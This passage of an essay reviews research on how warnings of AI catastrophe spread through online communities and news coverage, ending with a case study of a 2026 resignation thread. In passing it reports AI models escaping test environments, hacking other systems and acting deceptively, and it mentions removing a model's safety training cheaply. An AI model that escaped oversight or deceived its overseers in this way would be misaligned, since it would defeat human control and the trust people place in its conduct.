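A clean test of the speaker's effect would keep the warning fixed and change only whether it is attributed to a scientist, a company head, a former employee or a politician. The party-cue experiments did something like this for policy arguments, but the tests of AI warnings from 2025 and 2026 only partly isolate the speaker's effect. Field, for example, randomly assigned experts to read a passage by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy or the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that didn't mention extinction. The passages differ in argument and style, so even if one had a clearly larger effect, that wouldn't show that readers were responding to its author.

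Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) addresses the question more directly but is much less rigorous. In July and August 2026, the consultancy played scripts about AI risk to separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women. The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

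For August, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The consultancy reports "a sizable persuasive effect" and concludes that a real example was needed to make catastrophe plausible.

People may dismiss an executive's warning as hype when they wouldn't dismiss an incident that way. But Engagious publishes no figures, and it also changed other parts of the script. It replaced a weak argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and it admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction. Participants responded by naming *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*, but the association evidently didn't stop them taking the danger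 seriously.

One July result supports Trippenbach and colleagues' strategy. Participants favoured all six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaign for those policies may not need to persuade anyone that extinction is likely.

Online, the speaker also affects how many people hear a warning. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that one organisation's own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. ControlAI, a campaign group, sponsored an episode of the science programme SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. Viewers of such a programme may have trusted its presenters for years, and a short experiment with unfamiliar names cannot recreate that trust.

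### One exposure and many

Hoes and Gilardi, Hou and colleagues, Kestin and Soares, and Engagious all report same-day reactions, with no follow-up weeks later. This is a serious gap for understanding online communities, because their members see warnings repeatedly. How much of a warning's effect lasts until the next one can matter more than its initial size.

Suppose a warning raises someone's rating by 0.28 points, as in Hoes and Gilardi's February experiment, and the person reads one every week. If the whole effect fades within the week, the rating never rises more than 0.28 above its starting point. If half of the accumulated increase fades each week, it levels off at 0.56. If only a tenth fades, it approaches 2.8, most of the length of a five-point scale. An experiment that measures people straight after a single warning would give the same result in all three cases. The calculation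 assumes that later warnings work as well as the first, which the Harvard table gives some reason to doubt.

Earlier exposure could also hide part of a warning's effect, as it may have in the repeated climate experiment. Hoes and Gilardi's control group read no headlines during the experiment, but in 2024 its members could already have read many similar ones elsewhere.

Experiments that randomly assign individuals also miss how people influence one another. On a forum, a member may pick up a warning from the replies without opening it, or may read a rebuttal first. For *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the FrameWorks Institute ran survey experiments on messages about bias in AI and also held six two-hour discussions, each with six people, to see how they took up the messages in conversation. However, the participants were strangers, as in the transmission chains. An experiment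 would more closely resemble an online community if it randomly assigned whole existing groups to discuss a warning over several weeks.

Even an experiment on a real community's members could mislead if it showed them one more warning and measured the change. The Harvard audience's views changed least where people already knew the arguments. A forum could have made its members very worried over many years, and a new warning might now barely change their answers.

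## What records of posts show about AI risk talk

Online communities leave years of posts behind, so researchers can follow changes that a one-day experiment would miss. But researchers didn't assign what the posters read, which makes causes hard to establish, and what people post may differ from what they believe.

### Alarm without an accident

Neri and Cozman applied the amplification framework to Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018 to learn when users began to associate AI with risk and which risks they had in mind. They found that the risks were mostly existential, and that talk of them became popular after the last quarter of 2014. That December, the BBC reported Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end mankind. AI had caused no disaster, and Neri and Cozman concluded that experts who took public positions were the "real movers" of risk perception.

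AI risk is an unusual case for Kasperson and colleagues' framework. Their main example begins with a reactor accident, and they wanted to explain why the public was more alarmed than the experts. With AI, the experts raised the alarm themselves, before anything had gone wrong.

The framework can cover this case by treating an expert's warning as the risk event, since the 1988 definition is very broad. But the warning is then also the first message about the event. Researchers could compare the public reaction to Three Mile Island with the radiation released, but they could compare the reaction to Hawking's warning only with what he had said or with other experts' opinions.

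Neri and Cozman's evidence that experts caused the change is mostly timing. They acknowledge that tracing how the warnings spread would take a network analysis, which they left to later work. AI was also improving quickly in those years, which could have prompted both the experts' warnings and the public's interest.

### LessWrong after ChatGPT

The release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 gave people something more concrete to react to. To see how it changed discussion on LessWrong, one team classified 884 posts with the forum's AI risk and alignment tags from the year before the release and the year after.

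The team first read a sample and distinguished two ways of writing about risk. In abstract posts, people reason about a future superintelligence with its own goals, as in the paperclip story. In tangible posts, they start from what existing systems can do. One person reported, for example, that anyone with a single graphics processor and less than $200 could undo the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 model. The researchers then wrote 32 typical sentences of each kind and used a program to classify each post by which set it resembled more. The program's classifications matched the researchers' on 85% of 40 test posts.

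The tangible share rose from 28.5% before ChatGPT's release to 39.5% after it. It rose again, by less, after GPT-4's release in March 2023, but this second rise was no longer statistically significant when the researchers kept only the posts that the program had classified most confidently.

The falling share of abstract posts doesn't necessarily mean that perceived catastrophic risk was attenuated. About 60% of the posts were still abstract, and the number of abstract posts can grow while their share falls. Tangible posts may also alarm some readers more than abstract ones, since someone who finds superintelligence far-fetched could still take the Llama result seriously.

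The researchers also argue that the forum had not split into camps, because up to 94% of authors had written both kinds of post. That figure is hard to believe because the sample contains only about two posts per author, so nearly everyone would have had to write exactly one of each. When the researchers counted only the clearest posts, the overlap fell to 2.3%, but few authors can have written two such posts. It is therefore still unclear whether LessWrong has separate camps.

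### Experts and their audience on X

Another team collected 50,487 posts about ChatGPT, Midjourney and similar tools from 15,291 X users whose profiles described them as scientists, researchers or professors. The posts run from November 2022 to June 2023, a period that includes the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. These users mostly discussed practical subjects such as code, search and art, and the 36,315 replies were mainly about how to use the tools and how well they worked.

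But the team searched for product names, so its sample would omit a post about extinction that named no product. The result shows that experts' talk about chatbots was mostly practical, though there could still have been a lot of talk about catastrophe elsewhere on X.

The team also read 99 of the experts' posts and 901 replies to see which earned likes. It estimated that experts' posts received about 80% fewer likes when they corrected someone, while replies from the public received more than twice as many when they did so. Only a few of the 99 posts could have been corrections, so the estimate for experts may depend on a handful. If it holds more widely, an expert who corrects an exaggerated claim about extinction can expect a smaller audience than usual.

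### Where optimists and pessimists part ways

Most posts are too short to show why someone is worried. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) instead used long interviews from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. They had language models break each guest's view of AI risk into a chain of premises and label each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. The models also filled in premises the guest left unstated. Two human reviewers checked 200 chains and had no reservations about 196 of them.

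The researchers then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one and looked for conflicting premises. In one pair, Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer, argues that the dangers are manageable, partly because people will have AI assistants that block manipulative AI the way spam filters block junk mail. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replies, in effect, that controlling a superintelligence permanently would require enormously complex software that never has a bug. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

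Most pairs followed this pattern. Across roughly 7,500 conflicting pairs, 40% of the basic disagreements were about causal claims, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts, and only 11% about value judgements.

Koçak and colleagues suggest that theories based on values and worldviews would not have predicted this. But cultural cognition predicts something quite similar, because it holds that people's values shape their beliefs about how the world works. A guest who distrusts technology companies may sincerely express that distrust as a causal claim, for example that competition will make companies skip safety tests. The researchers make no claim about why the guests argue as they do.

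The result still suggests that new evidence could settle much of the dispute, at least among people open to it. But podcast guests are an unusual group, because one host chose them and they had hours to explain themselves.

### Attacks on people and attacks on AI

Koçak and colleagues worry that disagreements about causes and forecasts could harden into conflicts of identity. Parts of Reddit already look like that. For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities, written between November 2022 and June 2026. Four discuss AI in general, and the other 21 exist to support it, oppose it or argue about it. A language model labelled a post toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion, then identified the main target of each toxic post.

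| Type of community | Posts analysed | Toxic | Most common target of toxic posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-AI | 14,433 | 35.6% | People who oppose AI (67.2%) |
| Anti-AI | 41,447 | 29.1% | People who support AI (46.5%) |
| Mixed | 8,896 | 24.7% | Both sides about equally |
| General | 270,869 | 4.4% | AI systems and companies (67.5%) |

Much of the hostility in the partisan communities is towards people on the other side, though the smaller anti-AI communities mainly attack AI systems and companies. Individual communities vary so much in their share of toxic content that it is unclear whether the pro-AI or anti-AI side is ruder.

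The share of toxic posts in the 21 partisan communities rose from 24.3% in 2023 to 30.3% in 2024 and then stayed fairly level. When a new image generator started a trend of imitating Studio Ghibli films in March 2025, the number of posts more than doubled but the toxic share hardly changed. A surge in angry posts can therefore happen because more people are posting, even if nobody has become angrier.

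These figures are only indirect evidence about catastrophic risk, because many of the communities are about AI-generated art. They also can't show that joining a hostile community makes people hostile, since people who are already hostile may seek one out. Zhang and colleagues analysed only text, and dropped deleted posts and posts with little or no text. This removed 61% of the posts from the partisan communities, presumably including most of the memes.

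One of the anti-AI communities, r/AIDangers, is closer to the subject of catastrophic risk. In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) combined r/AIDangers posts from 2023 to 2025 with those of r/ChatbotAddiction. Alignment, existential risk and AI acting on its own were the main theme of 146 posts, or 12% of those they sorted, compared with 15% for addiction and dependency. Fear was concentrated in posts about control and technical risk. The 12% depends heavily on the choice of communities, however, because a forum about compulsive chatbot use was bound to add many posts on that topic.

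*What Does Reddit Actually Talk About When It Discusses AI Safety*, a looser look at Reddit in early 2026, began from its author's impression that threads about job losses, European regulation, trust in GPT-4o and AI consciousness appeared side by side. People who say they are worried about "AI safety" may not mean extinction.

### Left and right, and other platforms

Brooks and Dupuis (2025), in *AI discourse analyzed (we looked at essays, Twitter, Bluesky, Truth Social)*, compared two platforms whose users had left Twitter for opposite political reasons. They gathered about 500,000 posts from left-leaning Bluesky and 70,000 from right-leaning Truth Social, and used GPT-5 to extract claims about AI from 10,000 posts on each platform.

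Bluesky users mostly ridiculed concerns about AI safety. Truth Social users were more divided. Some cited Yudkowsky and Soares in good faith, while Dupuis found only hostility towards them on Bluesky. Users of both platforms distrusted technology billionaires and feared AI surveillance.

Bluesky users thought badly of the AI industry, but many also thought its products were overhyped, and someone who believes AI barely works has little reason to fear that it will take over. Distrust of a company can therefore attenuate perceived risk when the company's own leaders are among those warning about it. A simple reading of cultural cognition would predict the opposite, since egalitarians are supposed to believe warnings about industry.

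The comparison is rough. The post reports that 64% of Bluesky claims were "very negative" about AI, but a commenter pointed out its graph seemed to put 64% under "somewhat negative" and only 15% under "very negative". Dupuis replied that the work was exploratory and the Truth Social data weren't very good, but was much more confident that Bluesky had very little positive content about AI.

Evidence from video platforms is less directly related to catastrophic risk. *AI as We Describe It* (2025) compares how different channels, including TikTok, present language models in health care. Mentions of risks to the information ecosystem grew overall, but they were no more common on TikTok and Reddit than on other channels, and sometimes less common. The TikTok data end in August 2024, and discussion of health chatbots is weak evidence of how people talk about extinction.

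*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combined millions of newspaper articles and tweets with 57 interviews with AI professionals. It identified three main debates, about how developers build AI, whether AI has anything like a mind, and how people should use it. Whether to slow AI down or speed it up was central to the third debate, so accelerationists and their opponents are arguing over a question that people also discuss far outside their own forums.

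### What gets shared

All these records show what people wrote, but most users see only a small selection of it. Other users' choices and the platform's ranking algorithm determine which posts spread. On LessWrong, for example, votes determine which posts are prominent, and votes from members with a good track record count for more, so a post that pleases established members has an advantage.

On larger platforms, researchers have mostly studied political posts. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, found that people were substantially more likely to share posts about political opponents, and that mentions of opponents predicted sharing much better than emotional language did. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* examined posts by partisan accounts after the attempt on Donald Trump's life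 and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race in July 2024. Hostility to the other side was ordinarily the best predictor of engagement, but immediately after each event, expressions of solidarity predicted engagement better than they had before.

Posts expressing moral outrage also tend to spread further, though by less than researchers first thought. They originally estimated that each word carrying both moral judgement and emotion, such as "shameful", was associated with 20% more sharing. Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, ran a large replication and pooled the available studies, which lowered the estimate to 12%, with a margin from 6% to 19%. If the effect compounds, a post with three such words would get about 40% more shares than one with none, compared with 73% under the original estimate. These are correlations,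 so the subjects people write about in moral terms could explain part of the difference.

Popularity may in turn increase outrage. PsyPost's *Virality on social media intensifies moral panics according to new study* describes research by Curtis Puryear and colleagues on tweets about climate change, immigration and COVID-19. Posts about threats to society became more likely to provoke outrage as they went viral, especially when the threat suited readers' ideology. This resembles the loop in Moussaïd and colleagues' simulations, with audience size as an extra input.

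### What ranking adds

Ranking by engagement puts the posts that a user is likely to click on, reply to or linger over at the top of the feed. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tests the effect of this by comparing the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose for each of 806 users in February 2023 with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the same user followed.

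The tweets that the algorithm chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations), more anxiety (0.23) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents (0.24). Readers didn't prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected. Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on what users said they wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more posts that users already agreed with.

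This kind of ranking could benefit both sides of the AI argument. The algorithm favoured anxious and angry posts, so it might promote an anxious warning about extinction or an angry post about doomers over a careful post giving a 5% estimate with a wide margin of error. This is an extrapolation, since the audit didn't single out posts about AI.

### Experiments on real feeds

Only an experiment can show how an algorithm's selection of posts affects people, because an audit shows just what was selected. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 Americans for a week during the 2024 election campaign. People felt about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a 100-degree scale, when the extension pushed posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes far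 down the feed, and about 2.5 degrees colder when it added such posts. While scrolling, they reported less anger when these posts were demoted and more when they were added, but neither effect was detectable in the survey afterwards.

Piccardi and colleagues also found that these hostile posts attracted no more engagement than other political posts. This seems to conflict with the finding that hostility drives sharing. One possible explanation is that a small number of very active users do most of the sharing, so the totals mostly reflect their taste rather than the typical user's.

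In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative algorithms on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. The algorithms promoted content such as constructive posts, posts likely to appeal to both parties, or reliable news. Together they reduced hostility between parties by 0.03 standard deviations but had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. Time spent on X rose by about 20 seconds a day, while time on Facebook and Reddit fell by similar amounts.

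The extension could not alter what people saw in phone apps, which probably weakened the treatment. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such an algorithm for everyone, because people who write posts would adapt to it, but this plausible prediction is untested.

Experiments run with Meta during the 2020 election replaced the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones and found no effect on polarisation. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, give a reason to be careful with that result. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 X users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations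 in a conservative direction. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Neither change affected hostility between the parties.

The difference arose partly because people who switched to the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists, and people who followed such accounts kept following them after the algorithm was turned off. A test that only turns the algorithm off can therefore miss effects it has already had. Similarly, someone who discovers a few AI doomers or accelerationists through a ranked feed may keep reading them for years, regardless of how the algorithm later changes.

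None of these experiments measured how dangerous people think something is. Feeling colder towards a rival party differs from believing that AI could kill everyone, so we can't assume the effects would be the same size. Gauthier and colleagues came closest, because they found small changes in opinion on particular issues.

### What a count of posts leaves out

People who post are not a representative sample of the public. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of how Reddit users react to new chatbots, acknowledges this about its own data and adds that some posts may be AI-generated, which the researchers had no reliable way to identify. One person can also use automated accounts to look like a crowd, and money can buy attention, as the sponsored videos about AI risk show. These problems affect any count of posts, including the count of posts attacking AI safety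 in September 2026.

Keyword searches miss many relevant posts. When Zhang and colleagues tested one on the partisan Reddit communities, it kept fewer than a third of the relevant posts, so they collected everything instead. Irony makes posts harder to find and interpret. "Can't wait to be a paperclip" mentions neither AI nor risk, and a program that did find it might record it as enthusiasm. Brooks and Dupuis found that GPT-5 sometimes cited a sarcastic post as evidence for the opposite of what its writer meant. Unlike with a message in a laboratory chain, researchers often have to guess what prompted a joke on X.

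A rise in posts is also weak evidence of a rise in belief. *AI Is Turning Too Human* (2026) reports that posts matching AI keywords made up 0.43% of submissions to r/teenagers from 2023 to 2025 and 1.08% from January to July 2026. Part of that increase came from a one-third fall in total submissions. The number of matching posts per month grew only from about 260 to 430, and if total submissions had held steady, the share would have reached only about 0.72%. A post that matches an AI keyword may also be about something other than risk, such as homework.

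## Case study: the Anthropic resignation thread of September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation thread left enough of a record to trace how the warning got from its author to a senator and how it changed on the way, which a count of posts can't show.

Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. On the evening of 8 September 2026, Pacific time, he announced in seven posts on X that he had quit. In the posts, quoted in *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that far surpasses people and builds its own successors. He wrote that executives tone down their fears for the press, and that a solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. As Stanciuc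 (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon objected that the companies' safety work can't withstand the pressure of the race, and that private companies shouldn't make such decisions alone. He did not accuse them of faking that work.

Within hours, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

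The thread had more than 100 million views by the next day. Within about 48 hours, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty on superintelligence. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging companies to pace AI development without halting it. The next day he told CNN he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

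A backlash had already begun. Commentators on the tech right attacked Coxon and AI safety groups, and President Trump posted that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX". By 25 September the thread had 173 million views.

### What each station changed

In the amplification framework, the thread was the risk event, and Hubinger, reporters, politicians and ordinary users were the stations that passed it on. But the thread also drew on earlier events. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by MPR News.

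The warning's deadline changed as people repeated it. Coxon wrote that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", which was about four years away. Hubinger added a probability but gave a later deadline, "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. The summary at the top of paddo's page changed this to "over 10% this decade", making the deadline about six years earlier. Huxiu's *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026), a Chinese translation of an essay about the affair, has Coxon warning of extinction by the end of the century.

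The Associated Press reported that the posts had reached more than 100 million people. X counts views, and one person can account for several.

Other people repeated the alarm but attached it to a different danger. Citizen Jane (2026), a user of the social network UpScrolled, shared Coxon's warning along with another writer's claim that AI exists for mass surveillance and automated weapons. Writers also described the speakers' rank differently. Stanciuc called Hubinger a "serving executive", while the science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, described Coxon as a junior researcher and said both men might be "mere foot soldiers".

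The treaty proposal, Amodei's essay and the attacks on safety groups would all count as secondary effects if the thread caused them. It probably did not cause all of the political response, since Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, was already working on a bill to pause AI development. Critics' attacks on METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, are easier to trace. They followed Amodei's essay, which invited outside evaluators to monitor Anthropic.

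Many readers had no obvious way to respond. Forlini (2026), a reporter who covers AI, complained that Coxon had left the public anxious without telling people what to do.

### Why this resignation and not the others

Others had already quit over the same danger. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate with far more standing than Coxon, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risk.

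Paddo credits the replies, because senior people agreed in public this time, whereas colleagues had mostly kept quiet after earlier resignations. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, credits the timing. He argues that a year of AI incidents and mathematical breakthroughs had made people more receptive than they were to earlier warnings. He adds that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal, and that Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher who warns about AI, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day.

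All of these explanations are plausible, and one case can't separate them. Researchers also tend to study this thread because it spread, which makes any feature of it look like a cause. Comparing it with the quieter resignations helps a little. Leike and Sharma also gave up jobs, so the sacrifice alone can't explain why Coxon's post got 28 times as many views as Leike's. The argument wasn't new, so novelty can't explain the difference either.

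### What quitting proved

A costly signal is an act that shows sincerity because it requires a sacrifice that an insincere person would not make. The term is unrelated to the signals in the amplification framework. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea for education in 1973. If a degree takes much more effort for less able students, employers can treat it as evidence of ability even if the courses taught nothing useful.

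For a resignation, the condition is:

Insincere person's gain from quitting < cost of quitting < sincere person's gain from quitting

Suppose quitting with a public warning costs a researcher $1 million in pay and shares. Someone who doesn't believe the warning might value the resulting fame at $300,000, and so would stay. Someone who does believe it gets the same fame, but also gains a chance to help prevent a catastrophe and no longer has to help cause one. If those two things are worth more than $700,000 to them, they leave.

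Nobody has published the actual figures for Coxon. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) repeats reports that Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares vested, but doesn't give their value. Reports of how long he worked there range from six weeks to four months. If he joined in July, as paddo writes, it was at most ten weeks.

The thread made Coxon famous, which offsets some of what he gave up by resigning. But the fame he could have expected matters more here than the fame he got, and earlier resignations gave him little reason to expect 173 million views. Lambert thinks nobody involved knew the thread would spread so far. Coxon also said he was leaving the industry, although he has since told TIME that he hopes to explain the coming years of AI to the public.

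Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, objects that Coxon wasn't an ordinary programmer who became frightened by his own work. Coxon had ties to effective altruism, the movement behind much AI safety funding, before he joined OpenAI. This is a fair objection to the popular version of the story, because if Coxon already believed in the danger, his resignation is weaker evidence that he saw something alarming inside the labs. But his earlier belief isn't evidence that he is insincere, since a person who has worried about something for years probably means it. Goertzel himself calls Coxon's fears "heartfelt".

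Even perfect proof that Coxon is sincere would be only weak evidence of the danger. For example, a reader might be 50% sure that he is sincere and think a sincere researcher is five times as likely to quit like this as an insincere one. After the resignation, the reader should be 83% sure. If the reader puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20% given that Coxon is sincere and 10% given that he isn't, the resignation raises their overall estimate only from 15% to about 18%.

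Coxon's evidence is much better on what his colleagues think than on whether AI will cause extinction. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) rejects the forecast of extinction but accepts that someone with three years in these companies can testify to common opinions there. Hubinger, Marks and Benton then confirmed what Coxon had described.

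### Staying, and sounding calm

Hubinger gave worse odds than most experts do but kept his job, which looks like a contradiction to many readers. Wennerberg paraphrases the reply as if Hubinger had come to terms with the apocalypse "by making the obvious decision of becoming a safety lead".

Staying is reasonable if Anthropic would build the same models without Hubinger, since his leaving would remove a safety researcher without slowing anything down. But someone who didn't believe the warning and liked the salary would also stay, so an outsider can infer almost nothing about Hubinger's sincerity from his decision to stay.

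He may also have taken a risk by replying, because he admitted that his employer had no plan while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The risk was probably small, since the company's chief executive, Amodei, agreed with Coxon five days later. Amodei risked even less by agreeing. Paddo remarks that his agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing", since his plan let Anthropic keep training models at a pace it chose.

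Tone can also make readers doubt that researchers believe their own warnings. In November 2026 the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris wrote that there was perhaps a 20% chance that within a year misaligned AI would leave his readers dead, enslaved or unable to live normally because of the wider damage. Wennerberg thought dry qualifiers obscured the warning. He contrasts such researchers with the protesters of Stop AI, some of whom chained themselves to OpenAI's gates or lived in homeless shelters to keep campaigning, and writes that nobody would accuse the protesters of not believing in the danger.

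The protesters gained credibility by making sacrifices. Anyone can sound calm or panicked without sacrificing anything, so tone is a poor test of what people believe. But the sacrifices that prove sincerity can also make a speaker's judgement look unsound. Wennerberg thinks the protesters have gone "a little bit mad", which gives little reason to trust their judgement about probabilities.

### Was it a cascade?

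The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the episode a preference cascade, in which people who had kept a view to themselves discover that others share it and begin to say it openly, without anyone having to change their mind.

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described two processes that can change people's minds about a danger. In an informational cascade, people who know little about the danger treat other people's apparent beliefs as evidence. Each person who adopts the belief makes it look better supported to the next, even if nobody has added any information. In a reputational cascade, people say whatever wins approval or avoids blame, regardless of what they think. Kuran and Sunstein argue that the two often combine. As more people talk about a danger, examples of it come to mind more easily, which makes it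 seem more likely.

Mowshowitz's label fits the people inside the labs fairly well. Hubinger, Marks and Benton knew for themselves what their colleagues believed, so they weren't just copying Coxon. But they may not have been hiding much, since in July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development.

There are signs of an informational cascade among reporters and their audiences. Ball complains that most coverage assumed the people making the technology must know best. A viewer could easily count Coxon, Hubinger, Marks and Benton as four separate reasons to worry. If each gave independent evidence that doubled the odds of a catastrophe, together they would multiply the odds by 16, but if all four had absorbed the same arguments from the same friends, their combined evidence might do little more than double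 the odds.

Their independence therefore matters, and Duncan (2026) questions it in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, which traces the warnings to the rationalist community. In Huxiu's version of the essay, the people who evaluate AI companies and the people they evaluate belong to one circle of 40 or 50 acquaintances, with no system for handling conflicts of interest. The essay is hostile and that number is hard to check, but the problem is real. Because the four are colleagues, their agreement is good evidence of what people at Anthropic believe, but much weaker evidence that the belief is true than four independent accounts would be.

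A reputational cascade is harder to establish. Lambert suspects that some politicians took up the issue because it was gaining attention. He may be right, but showing it would take evidence of what they privately thought. The same process could equally have driven the backlash, since a commentator whose followers despise "doomers" can gain from joining in.

Many people could also have become worried independently, since millions had seen AI models escape their tests and solve famous problems in mathematics. To distinguish this simpler explanation from a cascade, researchers would have to show some people the thread alone and others the thread with its replies and view count.

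### The hype accusation, premise by premise

Coxon anticipated the hype accusation. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication, replied that a warning can be both alarm and advertisement, "intentional or not". Serazio's article in Fortune, *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), supplies the core of a version that doesn't need anyone to be lying:

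1. AI companies need investors and customers to believe that their technology is extraordinarily powerful.
2. A warning that AI could kill everyone implies that it is.
3. So the warning helps the companies, whatever the speaker intends.
4. Messages that help a rich industry get repeated more than messages that don't.
5. So the public hears such warnings more often than the evidence justifies, and should discount them.

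The claim about what companies need is hard to dispute. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing share offerings that Serazio expects to be worth a trillion dollars.

It is less obvious that a warning of extinction meets that need. Serazio jokes that an AI able to wipe out civilisation can surely handle some work emails. But customers want a product that does what it is told, and airlines don't advertise the risk of a fatal crash. When Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials, he found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. If fear of extinction sold products, we might expect companies to use it in their advertisements.

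Investors could still react differently from customers. This could be tested by checking whether share prices, private valuations or sales rise after prominent warnings, but none of the thread's critics offers such a test.

Another form of the accusation concerns regulation. The journalist Kat Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, calls apocalyptic claims a proven way to build market hype and influence government rules. The suspicion is reasonable for a plan like Amodei's, because a large company can afford audits and licences that would put a small rival out of business. It fits Coxon poorly, because the temporary ban he suggested would stop Anthropic from improving the models it sells.

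The premise about repetition is the strongest, because it explains how sincere people could still mislead the public. Ball argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate for years and now seems to believe its own myth. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, blames reporters for letting the industry talk them into doomsday coverage. Lambert, who does not question Coxon's motives, finds that people at the leading labs work with a "religious energy" that distorts their forecasts.

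However, the warnings are older than the products. Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, the year before OpenAI was founded. The industry also doesn't always welcome the warnings. Zeff (2025) reported in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that in October 2025 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, publicly questioned the motives of AI safety groups, which would be odd if those groups were giving the company free advertising.

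Even if every premise holds, the conclusion is only that people should discount the warnings, and by an unknown amount. Arguments about hype often run three different claims together:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | The Coxon case |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker gains from the warning | Money, status or influence that follows from it | Coxon gave up shares and gained fame; Anthropic's gain is possible but unmeasured |
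| The speaker is insincere | Private remarks that contradict the public ones | Coxon reported the opposite, that executives are more afraid in private |
| The warning is false | Reasons why AI won't cause extinction | Depends on technical arguments, not on anyone's motives |

A locksmith who warns about burglars gains from the warning, probably means it, and may or may not be right about the neighbourhood.

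### Critics who argue with the claim itself

Lambert gives one of the clearer technical replies. The fear of a sudden catastrophe depends heavily on recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI. Lambert expects this process to be "lossy". People still have to make decisions and allocate computing power, and he thinks models that are superhuman at mathematics and programming remain weak at intuition and creativity, so each round would yield less than the labs expect. He considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but takes AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological threats seriously.

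This argument could turn out wrong, since it depends on weaknesses that later models may not have. Lambert also concedes that many of the researchers he disagrees with have been right about AI's progress "again and again". But evidence can settle his objection, and it would be just as strong if Coxon had been paid to resign.

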